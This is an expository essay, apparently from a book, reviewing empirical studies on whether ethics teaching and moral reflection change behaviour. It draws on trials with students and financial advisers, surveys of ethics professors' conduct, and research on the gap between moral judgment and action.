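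Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise the results for the first academic year, which cover 49,289 lunches and dinners bought by 215 economics students. Among students who heard the talk, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. Among the others, who had heard about economic inequality, it stayed at 65 to 67 per cent. *Eating to Save the Planet*, a briefing on the same trial by the Vegan Society, a campaigning organisation, gives a more favourable account, describing an effect that was strongest in the first semester but still statistically significant over the whole year. The longest follow-up, *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (2023), covers more than 100,000 meals and reports a fall of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal.

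These accounts are hard to reconcile. The trial had only ten classes, and by chance its two groups already differed by 7 points or more before the talk, so the estimate depends a good deal on how the researchers adjust for that difference. The three-year figures are based on more meals and probably deserve more weight. But they come from one small college, and students who graduated or stopped using the cafeteria presumably dropped out of the data.

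If the effect did last three years, habit could explain it better than memory. A student who tries the bean burrito because of a talk, and likes it, has a reason to keep ordering it even after forgetting the talk. Concern for others may not have been the only reason for trying it, because the speaker also described the health benefits of eating less meat.

### More ethics in a licensing exam

Investment advisers can do people more serious harm than students can at lunch. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied a change to the Series 66, an exam that Americans take to qualify as advisers. Until 2010, 80 per cent of the questions covered rules and ethics, such as the duty to act in the client's interest and the conditions for holding a client's money. The other 20 per cent covered technical subjects such as capital market theory. From 2010, each made up half.

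The researchers followed nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017, and compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than those who had passed the newer one. According to Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, about 8 per cent of people in the industry have some misconduct on their record. The offences range from not telling a client about a risk to forging signatures and theft.

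The shopkeeper's inequality, *g* > *pL* + *c*, helps separate the possible reasons. Revising for the older exam might have taught people which practices regulators punish, raising their estimates of *p* and *L*. It might have made them more reluctant to cheat a client even in secret, raising *c*. It might also have stopped them breaking rules by accident, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Walsh reports in *Can ethics be taught?* that the gap also appeared for fraud and theft, which people know are wrong without studying for an exam.

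Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam altered advisers' view of acceptable conduct, citing evidence on which advisers left firms in trouble. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts, its advisers who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave. Across the industry, advisers who had passed that exam were also 6.5 per cent more likely to leave firms before a major scandal. They may have left because they disliked dishonest work, but they may also have wanted to protect their careers, and knowing the rules well may have helped them see trouble coming sooner.

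Two other things could explain part of the gap. The newer exam had more technical questions as well as fewer ethical ones, so perhaps it produced advisers who sold more complicated products and therefore received more complaints. The records, like those of criminal convictions, also miss any misconduct that advisers managed to hide. The gap for obvious offences is so large that these are unlikely to explain all of it.

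New advisers responded most to the exam, while those who had already committed misconduct, or who worked where it was common, often did not respond at all. In *Can ethics be taught?*, Roddel (2019) reports the researchers' interpretation that early exposure to the rules prepares people to behave properly later. First-year advisers have not yet learned what their colleagues tolerate, so the exam may influence them before their colleagues do.

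### Does economics make people selfish?

Economics students study models for years in which everyone pursues his own interest, and some economists have worried about how this affects them. Frank, Gilovich and Regan studied the question in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). In their prisoner's dilemmas, economics students defected about 60 per cent of the time and other students about 39 per cent. In a survey of American professors, about 9 per cent of the economists said they gave nothing to charity, a higher share than in any other field surveyed.

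Selfish people may choose economics, so these gaps don't show that studying it made anyone selfish. Frank and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by questioning students at the start and end of a term. They asked, for instance, whether the students would return a lost envelope of cash. Students whose lecturer specialised in game theory shifted more towards saying they would act dishonestly than students in an astronomy class did. But the study compared only a few classes, and it measured what people said they would do.

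Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left 64 stamped, addressed envelopes in university classrooms, each containing $10. Students returned 56 per cent of those left in economics classes and 31 per cent of those left in other classes. The sample is too small to prove that economists are more honest than other people, but the result is some evidence against the view that they are much less honest.

Donation records give a better test, because they cover the same people before and after they study. At the University of Zurich, students decide every semester whether to add a few francs to their fees for two funds that help other students. Frey and Meier (2003) found that students of economics and business gave less often than others. The gap already existed when they enrolled, before their first lecture, and did not grow as they studied, which suggests that people less inclined to give were more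 likely to choose these subjects.

Bauman and Rose (2011) found much the same among economics majors at the University of Washington. Students majoring in other subjects, though, became less likely to donate after taking an economics course. Perhaps the course could change only those who did not already think like economists. Girardi and colleagues (2024) measured students' generosity and their expectations of others before and after four microeconomics courses, and found no discernible effect on selfishness.

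Self-selection seems to explain most of the difference, and any effect of the teaching on values is probably small. The large gap in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence about character, because economics students have seen the game in a textbook and some may have treated the experiment as an exam question to which "defect" was the right answer.

### Managers with business degrees

Business education may have larger effects because its graduates set other people's pay. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, followed firms in the United States and Denmark that replaced a manager who had no business degree with one who did. Within five years, wages were 6 per cent lower in the United States and 3 per cent lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. Sales, investment and employment grew no faster than before.

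The researchers also studied firms whose foreign demand rose for reasons outside their control. Managers without business degrees shared some of the extra profit with their workers, while managers with business degrees did not. Both groups were equally good at increasing sales. Business graduates therefore don't seem to pay lower wages because they are better at running a firm, though they might still be better at bargaining over pay.

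Firms may hire a business graduate when they already intend to hold wages down, so Acemoglu and colleagues examined cases in which the previous manager had retired or died. People who are reluctant to share profits may also choose to study business. To address this for Denmark, the researchers used the fact that young people often follow role models in choosing a degree, and treated whether someone happened to know a role model in business as a matter of chance. They conclude that the effect on wages comes from practices and values that people acquire in business education. This conclusion is less secure than the rest of the study, because a role model in business could influence someone's attitude to workers as well as their choice of degree.

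Even if the conclusion is right, these managers need not care less about other people. A manager who has learned that his duty is to the shareholders may refuse his employees a pay rise with a clear conscience and still be generous with his own money at home. In that case, education has left his employees poorer by changing his moral judgment about whose claims come first at work.

### Mentors and rivals

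Neither of the two trials that come closest to measuring a change in values taught ethics. One of these, *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse and colleagues, 2020), studied a German programme that gives primary-school children a mentor for a year, usually a university student, who meets them about once a week to cook, play or go on outings. The researchers offered places at random to children from disadvantaged families. They measured how much the children gave away in simple sharing games and how far they trusted others, and asked the mothers how considerate their children were. Children with mentors became more prosocial than those without, enough to close most or all of the gap with better-off children, and the difference remained two years after the programme ended.

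The mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, which may have biased their answers, but the sharing games do not have this problem. Spending an afternoon each week with a friendly adult also changes much besides a child's sympathy. It changes the child's beliefs, for example, because a child who has met one more reliable person has better reason to trust others.

*The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality* (Kosse, Rajan and Tincani, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) examined a setting with the opposite effect. Chile introduced a policy that guaranteed a university place to the top 15 per cent of pupils in certain disadvantaged schools. In 2016 the government randomly chose 64 new schools for the policy from 221 eligible ones, and the study compared them with 64 of the rest. Pupils learned of the policy at the start of their last two years. In the selected schools, a classmate's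 good grades could keep a pupil from getting the guaranteed place, whereas in the other schools they did him practically no harm because his chance of a place depended on a national exam.

At the end of the two years, 5,371 pupils rated themselves on three questions about returning favours, trusting people and helping others without expecting anything in return. Pupils in the competitive schools scored 0.12 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The effect was larger for boys (0.13) than for girls (0.08).

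During the competition, pupils may have become less helpful only as a strategy, since explaining the homework to a rival could put them at a disadvantage. That incentive disappeared when school ended, so the gap in helpfulness should have closed if the policy had not changed pupils' values or habits. Four years later, it was still about 0.15 standard deviations. The gap did not seem to be shrinking even among pupils who had ranked too low for the policy to affect their chances of university, so competition at university is unlikely to have sustained it.

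The later result is less certain than it sounds. Only 1,018 people answered the second survey, about a fifth of the original group, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.27 to −0.02. For the questions about people in general, excluding those about former classmates, the interval just includes zero. Two of the three traits are also poor measures of values, since trust is a belief and returning favours can be self-interested. The question about helping without reward is more relevant here, and it showed a weaker effect than the question about favours. All the answers are self-reports, and pupils who spent two years comparing themselves with others may simply judge their own kindness more harshly.

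### Which lessons change conduct

The ethics classes and the exam had an advantage over the schooling reforms because they covered the specific act that researchers later counted. Students often fail to use even physics or mathematics outside the classroom, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that they do better when the connection is easy to see. A student who has read about factory farms can easily connect the reading to choosing a sandwich, whereas a pupil who learned about solidarity in 1955 had to apply it, unprompted, to a charity appeal in 2012.

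New information seems less important. Most Californian students have heard the case for vegetarianism before, and nearly all the advisers must have known that theft is wrong before they took the exam. It may be enough to remind people of a familiar fact while they can still act on it. This would also explain why the exam had little effect on people who had already settled into bad habits.

Penalties probably helped in the exam study, where advisers who broke the rules could lose their livelihoods, but no one punished the students for buying chicken. The mentors seem to have changed children without relying on arguments, facts or penalties. A year of regular company may influence people in ways that a single class cannot, or younger children may be easier to influence. A trial could help separate these explanations by giving some teenagers a mentor and others a course in ethics, then comparing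 how the two groups share money.

To find out whether a lesson has changed students' values, researchers would need to look at conduct the lesson did not mention. A student who has come to care more about animals should also buy fewer eggs from caged hens, and perhaps give to an animal shelter, while one who has only learned to associate ham with an unpleasant film will do neither. The only conduct the Riverside studies measured was buying meat. On the questionnaire, the meat and charity groups answered questions about sex and copyright similarly, so there was no sign that a class on one moral question had made students stricter about others.

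## Do professional ethicists behave better?

If a 50-minute class can lead students to buy a little less meat, people who study ethics for a living might behave noticeably better than the rest of us. Schwitzgebel, who ran the meat class, had been testing this since 2007 with Joshua Rust, a philosopher at Stetson University. They mostly compare ethicists, identified by the research interests on university web pages, with other philosophers. The two groups have similar jobs and training and differ mainly in moral expertise.

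*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) lists 18 measures of conduct. Ethicists did not differ detectably from other professors on 15 of them and looked worse on one. On the remaining two, the result depended on which other professors they were compared with.

### Missing books, votes and conference manners

Ethicists looked worst in a study of missing library books. For *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?*, Schwitzgebel (2009) checked catalogue records for philosophy books in 32 academic libraries, 13 American and 19 British according to Discover's *What's Next, Climate Researchers Driving Hummers?* He focused on obscure recent books, which mostly professors and advanced students borrow. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books of similar age and popularity. Among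 classics published before 1900, ethics books were about twice as likely to be missing.

Some readers suspected that law students, who also borrow ethics books, were responsible for the missing ones. Bioethics Today's *Of Course Ethics Books Are the Most Stolen Philosophy Books* reproduces Schwitzgebel's reply that, when he left out books that law libraries often held, the missing rates were 8.3 per cent for ethics books and 5.7 per cent for other philosophy books.

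A catalogue doesn't show who took a book, though, or whether they stole it or lost it. The main comparison also depends on very few books. Of the 778 ethics books, 66 were missing, compared with about 44 if they had gone missing at the same rate as other philosophy books. That is a difference of about 22 books across 32 libraries, and a handful of people could have taken them. The study gives some reason to doubt that ethicists are especially careful with library books, but it is weak evidence that they steal more.

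Voting records are better in this respect because they identify the voter. In five American states, ethicists, other philosophers and professors of other subjects all voted about 1.1 times a year. Specialists in political philosophy voted no more often than the rest, but political scientists did. The records can therefore reveal differences between disciplines.

Schwitzgebel also checked who had paid to attend meetings of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional society for philosophers in the United States. Its Pacific Division charges speakers a modest registration fee. Between 2006 and 2008 it recorded payments from 74 per cent of participants in ethics sessions and 76 per cent of those in other sessions.

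At several American Philosophical Association meetings, Schwitzgebel, Rust and three colleagues recorded how audiences behaved. In both ethics and other sessions, people talked audibly over the speaker about once per hundred person-hours of attendance. About 12 per cent of each audience left litter behind, and 17 or 18 per cent left a cup. People entering or leaving let the door slam 18 per cent of the time in ethics sessions and 24 per cent in others. A few noisy sessions may explain this difference, because the median ethics session was no quieter than the median session on other topics.

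Audiences at sessions on environmental ethics did leave less litter. Only 2 of 67 people left any, compared with the 8 expected at the usual rate. With so many comparisons, one could easily show a difference this large by chance. But ethics sessions also attract philosophers who aren't ethicists, so all these observations would understate any real difference between ethicists and other philosophers.

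Rust and Schwitzgebel measured how professors treat students by sending professors emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, asking about office hours, choosing a major or a future course. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of the emails, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors of other subjects 58 per cent. Even with more than 3,000 emails, chance could account for these differences.

### What their colleagues think

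Philosophers who work with ethicists for years see much of their behavior that is never recorded. At an APA meeting in 2007, Schwitzgebel and Rust offered passers-by chocolate for filling in an anonymous questionnaire, and 277 people did so (*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists*, 2009).

In one version, 136 people compared the behaviour of ethicists with that of other philosophers. Of these, 35 per cent thought ethicists behave better, 46 per cent about the same and 19 per cent worse. After an earlier trial, Schwitzgebel (2007), in *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?*, had worried that a question about ethicists in general might bring particularly nasty ones to mind. In the other version, people therefore rated two colleagues separately, an ethicist and a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology (the study of what exists and what we can know). Alphabetical order determined which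 colleagues they rated, so they couldn't pick a notorious one. They rated the ethicist higher in 44 per cent of cases and lower in 30 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance.

Ethicists took a more favourable view of their own group than other philosophers did, according to BioEdge's *Are bioethicists bioethical?*, a news item on the study. Ratings of colleagues also reflect how likeable they are and whether they share the rater's politics. At most, the answers suggest that ethicists behave slightly better.

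### Could the studies have missed a difference?

A single measure can easily miss a moderate difference. For example, among philosophers eligible to give blood, 13 per cent of ethicists had done so recently, compared with 14 per cent of the others. But each group had only about 120 people, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points fewer donors among ethicists to 8 points more.

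Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore pooled 17 of their measures, counting how often people did something that most ethicists would disapprove of. Ethicists did so in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent of 9,568. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. At the favourable end, ethicists would misbehave about 7 per cent less often than other philosophers. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because the same professor could receive several emails. Most of the observations concern emails and conference manners, but when Schwitzgebel and Rust gave every measure equal weight, the rates were still close, at 30.1 and 31.0 per cent.

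Pooling the results doesn't help if the researchers measured the wrong things. Many of these acts are trivial, and an ethicist who gives away a tenth of her income might reasonably think that leaving a cup under a chair hardly matters. Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that they chose what was convenient to count. They did not find out whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or better resist a false ideology.

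Small acts are useful evidence because fear of being caught has little influence on them. A professor who ignores an email from an unfamiliar student, for example, will probably suffer no consequences. But if moral expertise improves conduct, we would expect the improvement mainly where the stakes are higher.

### A survey with some of the answers checked

Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors in the same five states about more important kinds of conduct, and published the survey as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Their manuscript, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), gives the results in detail. They wrote to 980 professors and received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects.

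The professors first rated various acts on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own conduct. Those who took the survey online couldn't go back and soften their ratings after seeing the later questions. On several issues, the professors answered a vague question and then a precise one. For example, they estimated how many meals with meat they ate in a week, then said whether they had eaten meat at their last evening meal, which is harder to fudge.

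The table shows the main answers. The figures for voting and emails come from the researchers' own records, and the rest from what the professors reported.

| Judgment or conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| A typical professor should give something to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
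| Gave at least 3% of income in 2008 | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Regularly giving blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Not registering as an organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Regularly voting is good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Votes per year | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Less than monthly contact with one's mother is bad | 73% | 74% | 71% |
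| No contact with her for over 30 days, if living | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Often ignoring students' emails is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Average number of replies to three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Paying dues to one's academic society is good | 66% | 69% | 65% |
| Said they were paying members | 78% | 78% | 87% |

When ethicists, other philosophers and other professors differed in their moral judgments, ethicists were usually the strictest, but they behaved no better overall. Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each person a point for each of seven kinds of good conduct, such as voting at least once a year and being an organ donor. Ethicists averaged 4.4 points, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5.

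Many of these professors described their conduct as better than the records showed it to be. Among ethicists who weren't on the APA's membership list, 44 per cent said they were members, as did 39 per cent of other philosophers who weren't on it. About half of all the professors claimed to answer every email from a student. Of the 122 who made this claim online and had received all three test emails, only 31 per cent had answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised. BioEdge reports that professors in the email study who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of emails had answered 64.3 per cent. The professors were much more accurate about voting. Of those whose records the researchers could find, 96 per cent had voted in the 2008 presidential election, and nearly everyone who claimed to have voted had done so.

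Exaggeration would distort the comparison only if one group did it more than another. Ethicists might have been more tempted, because admitting to eating meat after condemning it is embarrassing. But 56 per cent of both ethicists and other philosophers gave at least one answer that looked exaggerated, such as claiming to talk to their mothers every week and then saying they had last spoken a month ago. An honest person could also give such answers after an unusual month. The equal rates make it unlikely that ethicists exaggerated much more or less than other philosophers.

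### Meat

The three groups disagreed most about meat. Schwitzgebel uses the term "cheeseburger ethics" for the work of a professor who argues for vegetarianism and then goes to the cafeteria for a burger, according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019). The survey shows that such professors exist, since 27 per cent of the ethicists who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at their last evening meal. The figure was 52 per cent among ethicists who didn't think it was bad, so the ethicists' views and conduct were related to some extent.

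Whether ethicists as a group failed to act on their stricter views depends on how much less meat those views should have led them to eat. Among professors outside philosophy, 23 per cent of those who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it the evening before, and 51 per cent of the others. If ethicists had behaved like people outside philosophy who shared their opinions, the share who had eaten meat would have been

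0.60 × 23 + 0.40 × 51 ≈ 34 per cent.

At the one meal recorded for each person, 37 per cent of ethicists ate meat, compared with 45 per cent of those outside philosophy. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 18.5 percentage points lower among ethicists to 2.2 points higher. A single meal per person is too little evidence to show that ethicists ignored their own conclusions about eating meat.

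The comparison with other philosophers gives less evidence that moral expertise improves conduct. Ethicists condemned eating meat more often, but slightly more of them had eaten it the evening before. They reported fewer meals with meat per week, 4.1 against 4.6 (counting one professor's answer of "500" as 25). But this gap seems to come mostly from the higher share of women among the ethicists, 28 per cent against 17 per cent of the other philosophers in the survey's sample. Women reported about half as many meals with meat as men. Among women, ethicists reported 2.6 a week and other philosophers 2.5, while among men the figures were 4.9 and 5.1.

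Ethicists were also more likely to say they ate no mammals (27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 13 per cent of other professors). Schwitzgebel and Rust don't report these figures separately for men and women, so the same imbalance may explain some of the gap between the two groups of philosophers.

The gap between opinion and conduct was clearest among younger women in philosophy. Of the 27 female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 22 thought eating meat was bad, compared with 3 of the 41 older men outside philosophy. Yet 38 per cent of these women had eaten meat the evening before, almost the same as everyone else (37 per cent). With so few women in the sample, the true figure could easily be nearly 20 points lower.

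### Charity

Nine per cent of ethicists thought that a typical professor need not give to charity, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Among those who named a percentage of income to give, ethicists named a higher one (5.9 per cent, against 4.8). Among those who reported giving anything, ethicists gave an average of 3.7 per cent of their income, about the same as professors outside philosophy (3.6 per cent) and more than other philosophers (2.6 per cent).

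Ethicists look more generous than other philosophers, but not more generous than professors in general. Their lead over other philosophers is the largest difference in their favour on any of the measures, but nobody checked the donations that the professors reported.

Schwitzgebel and Rust did try to observe generosity directly, by promising half of the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they completed the survey. Among ethicists, 59 per cent replied with or without the offer. The response rate was higher with the offer among other philosophers (67 per cent, against 59 without it) and other professors (55 per cent, against 52). This is a poor test of generosity, because someone who gives thousands of dollars a year may not think a $10 donation is worth ten minutes. The difference in how ethicists and other philosophers responded to the offer could also easily be due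 to chance, so it does little to undermine what the professors reported.

Stricter views on charity did not go with closer agreement between judgment and conduct. The correlation between the share of income that people thought a typical professor should give and the share they gave themselves was 0.33 for ethicists, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.62 for other professors. The order was reversed for voting. The correlation between how good people thought regular voting was and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for other professors. Across all the issues, the correlations were similar (0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors), so ethicists did not act on their moral views more consistently than their colleagues.

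### German-speaking and Chinese professors

When Schwitzgebel and Rust reviewed their work in 2014, they noted that nobody outside their research group had confirmed it. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schönegger and Wagner (2019) then repeated Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries.

German-speaking ethicists also behaved no better on the whole. Their judgments followed a less regular pattern than in America, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than professors of other subjects. The exception was vegetarianism, as ethicists both condemned eating meat more strongly and reported eating less of it.

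Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, ran a version of the survey in mainland China, adding questions on Confucian virtues such as keeping appointments. They reached 4,482 professors, but only 368 replied. The response rate was 15.8 per cent among ethicists and less than 6 per cent in each of the other groups, so the respondents may be quite unusual. Like Schönegger and Wagner, they relied on self-reports.

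On most issues the Chinese groups reported similar conduct, including on the Confucian virtues. Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers (7.0 per cent of income against 3.9), but this result depended partly on how the researchers sorted people into groups. Ethicists were also much more likely to pay their academic society's fees (76 per cent, against about 43 per cent of the others). Hou and colleagues think this supports the view that moral reflection improves conduct. They describe the ethicists as stricter about the fees than professors outside philosophy, but in their data fewer ethicists thought paying was morally good (55 per cent against 70.5). A stronger belief that they ought to pay therefore doesn't seem to explain why ethicists paid more often.

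Chinese ethicists also reported eating fewer meals with meat than professors outside philosophy, 5.2 a week compared with 6.6. Ethicists in all three surveys thus reported eating less meat than people outside philosophy, so the German-speaking exception looks less like an accident. But moral condemnation can hardly explain the difference in China, where only 1 ethicist in 151 thought that eating meat was bad. Differences between the groups in income, age or the share of women could affect the results in any country. Sneddon (2020) considers psychological reasons why reflection might change people's diets and little else, but the Chinese answers are a reason to check first whether reflection caused the difference.

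Professors are fairly optimistic that moral reflection improves conduct. Hou and colleagues asked them to rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The Chinese professors averaged 7.4, and ethicists were the most confident. German-speaking professors averaged between 5 and 6, which is only slight agreement.

### Who becomes an ethicist?

None of these studies followed people from before they took up ethics. Perhaps ethics attracts people who are troubled by their own conduct, or who lack the quick sympathy that keeps others decent, and reflection then improves them only to average. Schwitzgebel and Rust take this possibility seriously but have no data on it. Ethics could just as well attract unusually conscientious students, in which case equal conduct later would mean that studying it had done them no good, or even some harm.

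Ethicists may also reflect on their own lives no more than other people do. As Hou and colleagues concede, the surveys test the effect of being an ethicist, and an ethicist may work on abstract questions such as whether moral statements can be true at all. If practical reflection improved conduct, specialists in applied ethics, who write about subjects like poverty and the treatment of animals, should have behaved better than specialists in the most abstract questions. In the American survey, the applied group scored 4.7 out of 8 on an extended index of good conduct, and the abstract group scored 4.6. With about a hundred people in each group, the survey could have detected only a fairly large difference.

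Everyone in these comparisons is highly educated, and most are presumably well above average in intelligence. The studies therefore estimate how much moral expertise adds for professors, who already have nearly every other benefit of education. On some measures, they had hardly any room to improve. In the 2008 election, 96 per cent of the professors with voting records voted, compared with 62 per cent of eligible Americans. Schooling or intelligence might explain much of that gap or none of it, and we can't find out which by comparing professors with each other.

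The lack of an average difference also doesn't rule out effects on individuals. Reflection may make some ethicists more considerate and help others excuse themselves. Schwitzgebel and Rust looked for such a split and found that scores on their seven-point index were equally spread out in all three groups, with a standard deviation of 1.2. But if reflection had raised half of the ethicists' scores by half a point and lowered the other half's by as much, the standard deviation would have grown only to √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3, which a survey of this size could easily miss.

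Reflection may also affect people before they specialise in ethics. Many philosophers must have met the argument against eating meat as students, as the undergraduates in Riverside did, and some of those it persuaded will have specialised in logic instead. Comparing ethicists with other philosophers would miss that effect, because both groups had met the argument. The American figures fit this idea, since philosophers outside ethics were more than twice as likely as other professors to think eating meat was bad, and less likely to have eaten it the evening before. The figures would fit equally well if people who already had doubts about meat were more likely to study philosophy.

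## Why does moral reasoning so often fail to change conduct?

Ethics professors judge some things more strictly than their colleagues do but behave about the same. Psychologists call this the judgment-action gap, and they measured it in schoolchildren and delinquents long before anyone studied it in philosophers.

Much of the research on the gap between moral reasoning and conduct goes back to Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who expected the gap to be small. He asked people about invented dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug if that is the only way to save his dying wife, and sorted their reasons into six stages of increasing maturity. Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues (2019), in *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education*, quote his view that "he who knows the good chooses the good", which is close to what Socrates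 argues in the *Protagoras*.

### How large is the gap?

Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed studies that compared people's moral reasoning with their honesty, altruism, delinquency and conformity. Better reasoners generally behaved better, though Blasi qualified this finding in each area. Darnell and colleagues credit him with estimating that moral reasoning accounts for only 10 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour, a correlation of about 0.32.

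Many later researchers replaced Kohlberg's long interviews with the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma, then rate and rank considerations that might decide it. They score higher if they favour judging laws and customs by ideals open to everyone's criticism, and lower if they favour appeals to the law as it stands or to somebody's personal stake. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, by the test's designers (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), cites a review in which scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of prosocial behaviour and professional decisions.

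Wu and Liu (2014), in *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior*, estimated the strength of the relation by pooling 50 studies with 16,738 participants and several measures of moral reasoning. The average correlation was 0.24 with ethical behaviour and −0.19 with immoral behaviour. Squaring these gives the share of variation in behaviour that reasoning accounts for, roughly 6 and 4 per cent. If both reasoning and conduct follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.24 means that 58 per cent of people in the better half for reasoning are also in the better half for conduct, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The link is about as strong as the one between Swedish men's intelligence scores and their giving or voting.

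The true relation may be stronger, because one act is a poor guide to how somebody generally behaves. Psychologists express this with

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁*r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how well each agrees with itself on repetition. The Defining Issues Test has a reliability of about 0.8. If a single act had a reliability of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.24 would imply a true one of 0.24/√(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.49. Some of the gap between judgment and conduct is therefore probably a gap in measurement.

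People who score high on the Defining Issues Test, a measure of moral reasoning, may behave better for reasons other than their reasoning. Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, and educated people differ from others in many ways. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, found that intellectually gifted adolescents outscored college freshmen four or five years older, which suggests that the test partly measures verbal ability. Rest and colleagues reply that scores still predict conduct and opinions after researchers account for verbal ability.

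Scores on the moral reasoning test typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65, so the test is a better guide to what someone thinks about the rights of accused criminals than to how they treat people. This may be partly by design. Rest and colleagues say that Kohlberg's approach suits questions about laws and institutions better than everyday matters such as punctuality and courtesy. Much of the conduct that researchers have measured among ethicists is of this everyday kind.

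### Between judging and acting

Someone who judges well can still fail to act well. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a view on which a person must notice that a situation raises a moral question, judge what is right, choose it over competing aims and then carry it through. If she managed each step 70 per cent of the time, she would act well in about 24 per cent of cases (0.7⁴). If a course in ethics improved only her judgment, to 90 per cent, that figure would rise to about 31 per cent. On this view, we should expect only a weak correlation between judgment and action.

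In an experiment by McNamee, students who had come for an interview about moral dilemmas met a young man who said he had taken drugs and needed help. The interviewer refused to help him. According to Kaplan's *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* (2026), 72 per cent of the students said that helping was right, but 57 per cent did not help. Students at higher stages of moral reasoning helped more often, so reasoning and conduct were at least related.

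Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary who were walking to another building to give a short talk. Some were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger after two others have passed him by, and the rest on jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Several students who were going to speak on the parable stepped over him. Of the students with time to spare, 5 of 8 helped the man, compared with 10 of the 22 who were due straight away and 1 of the 10 who believed they were late.

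Darley and Batson's study gives fairly good evidence that hurry affects whether people help, but little evidence about the effect of thinking about the Good Samaritan parable. Of the students who were going to discuss the parable, 10 of 19 helped, compared with 6 of the 21 others. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points fewer helpers to 54 points more. That range is too wide to show that the parable made no difference, although people often retell the study as proof that it didn't. Greenwald made much the same objection in *Does the Good Samaritan Parable Increase Helping?* (1975). Darley and Batson also thought that some of the hurried students were torn rather than callous, because the experimenter was relying on them to arrive. Others may not have realised that the man needed help.

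People also respond to different features of a case when they choose than when they judge. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas, with some saying whether an action was acceptable and others whether they would do it. A close relationship with the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they found acceptable.

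Selfishness can't explain every gap between moral judgment and conduct. According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of experiments with simulated emergencies, most people who read about pushing a man off a footbridge to save several others apply a rule against it, but in a simulation most act to save the larger number. They gain nothing by departing from their judgment. Some may not have known what they thought until they had to act.

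Blasi explained the gap by proposing that people act on a moral judgment when being a moral person is central to their sense of who they are. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies of this trait and found a correlation with conduct of 0.22, no higher than for moral reasoning. The correlation was higher in studies that relied entirely on people's own reports, so some participants may have overstated both how much being moral mattered to them and how well they behaved.

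### Does a moral judgment motivate by itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could make a moral judgment and be completely unmoved by it. Motivational internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motive to avoid it. Externalists think a person could see clearly that he was doing wrong and not care, because moral judgments move only people who also want to be moral.

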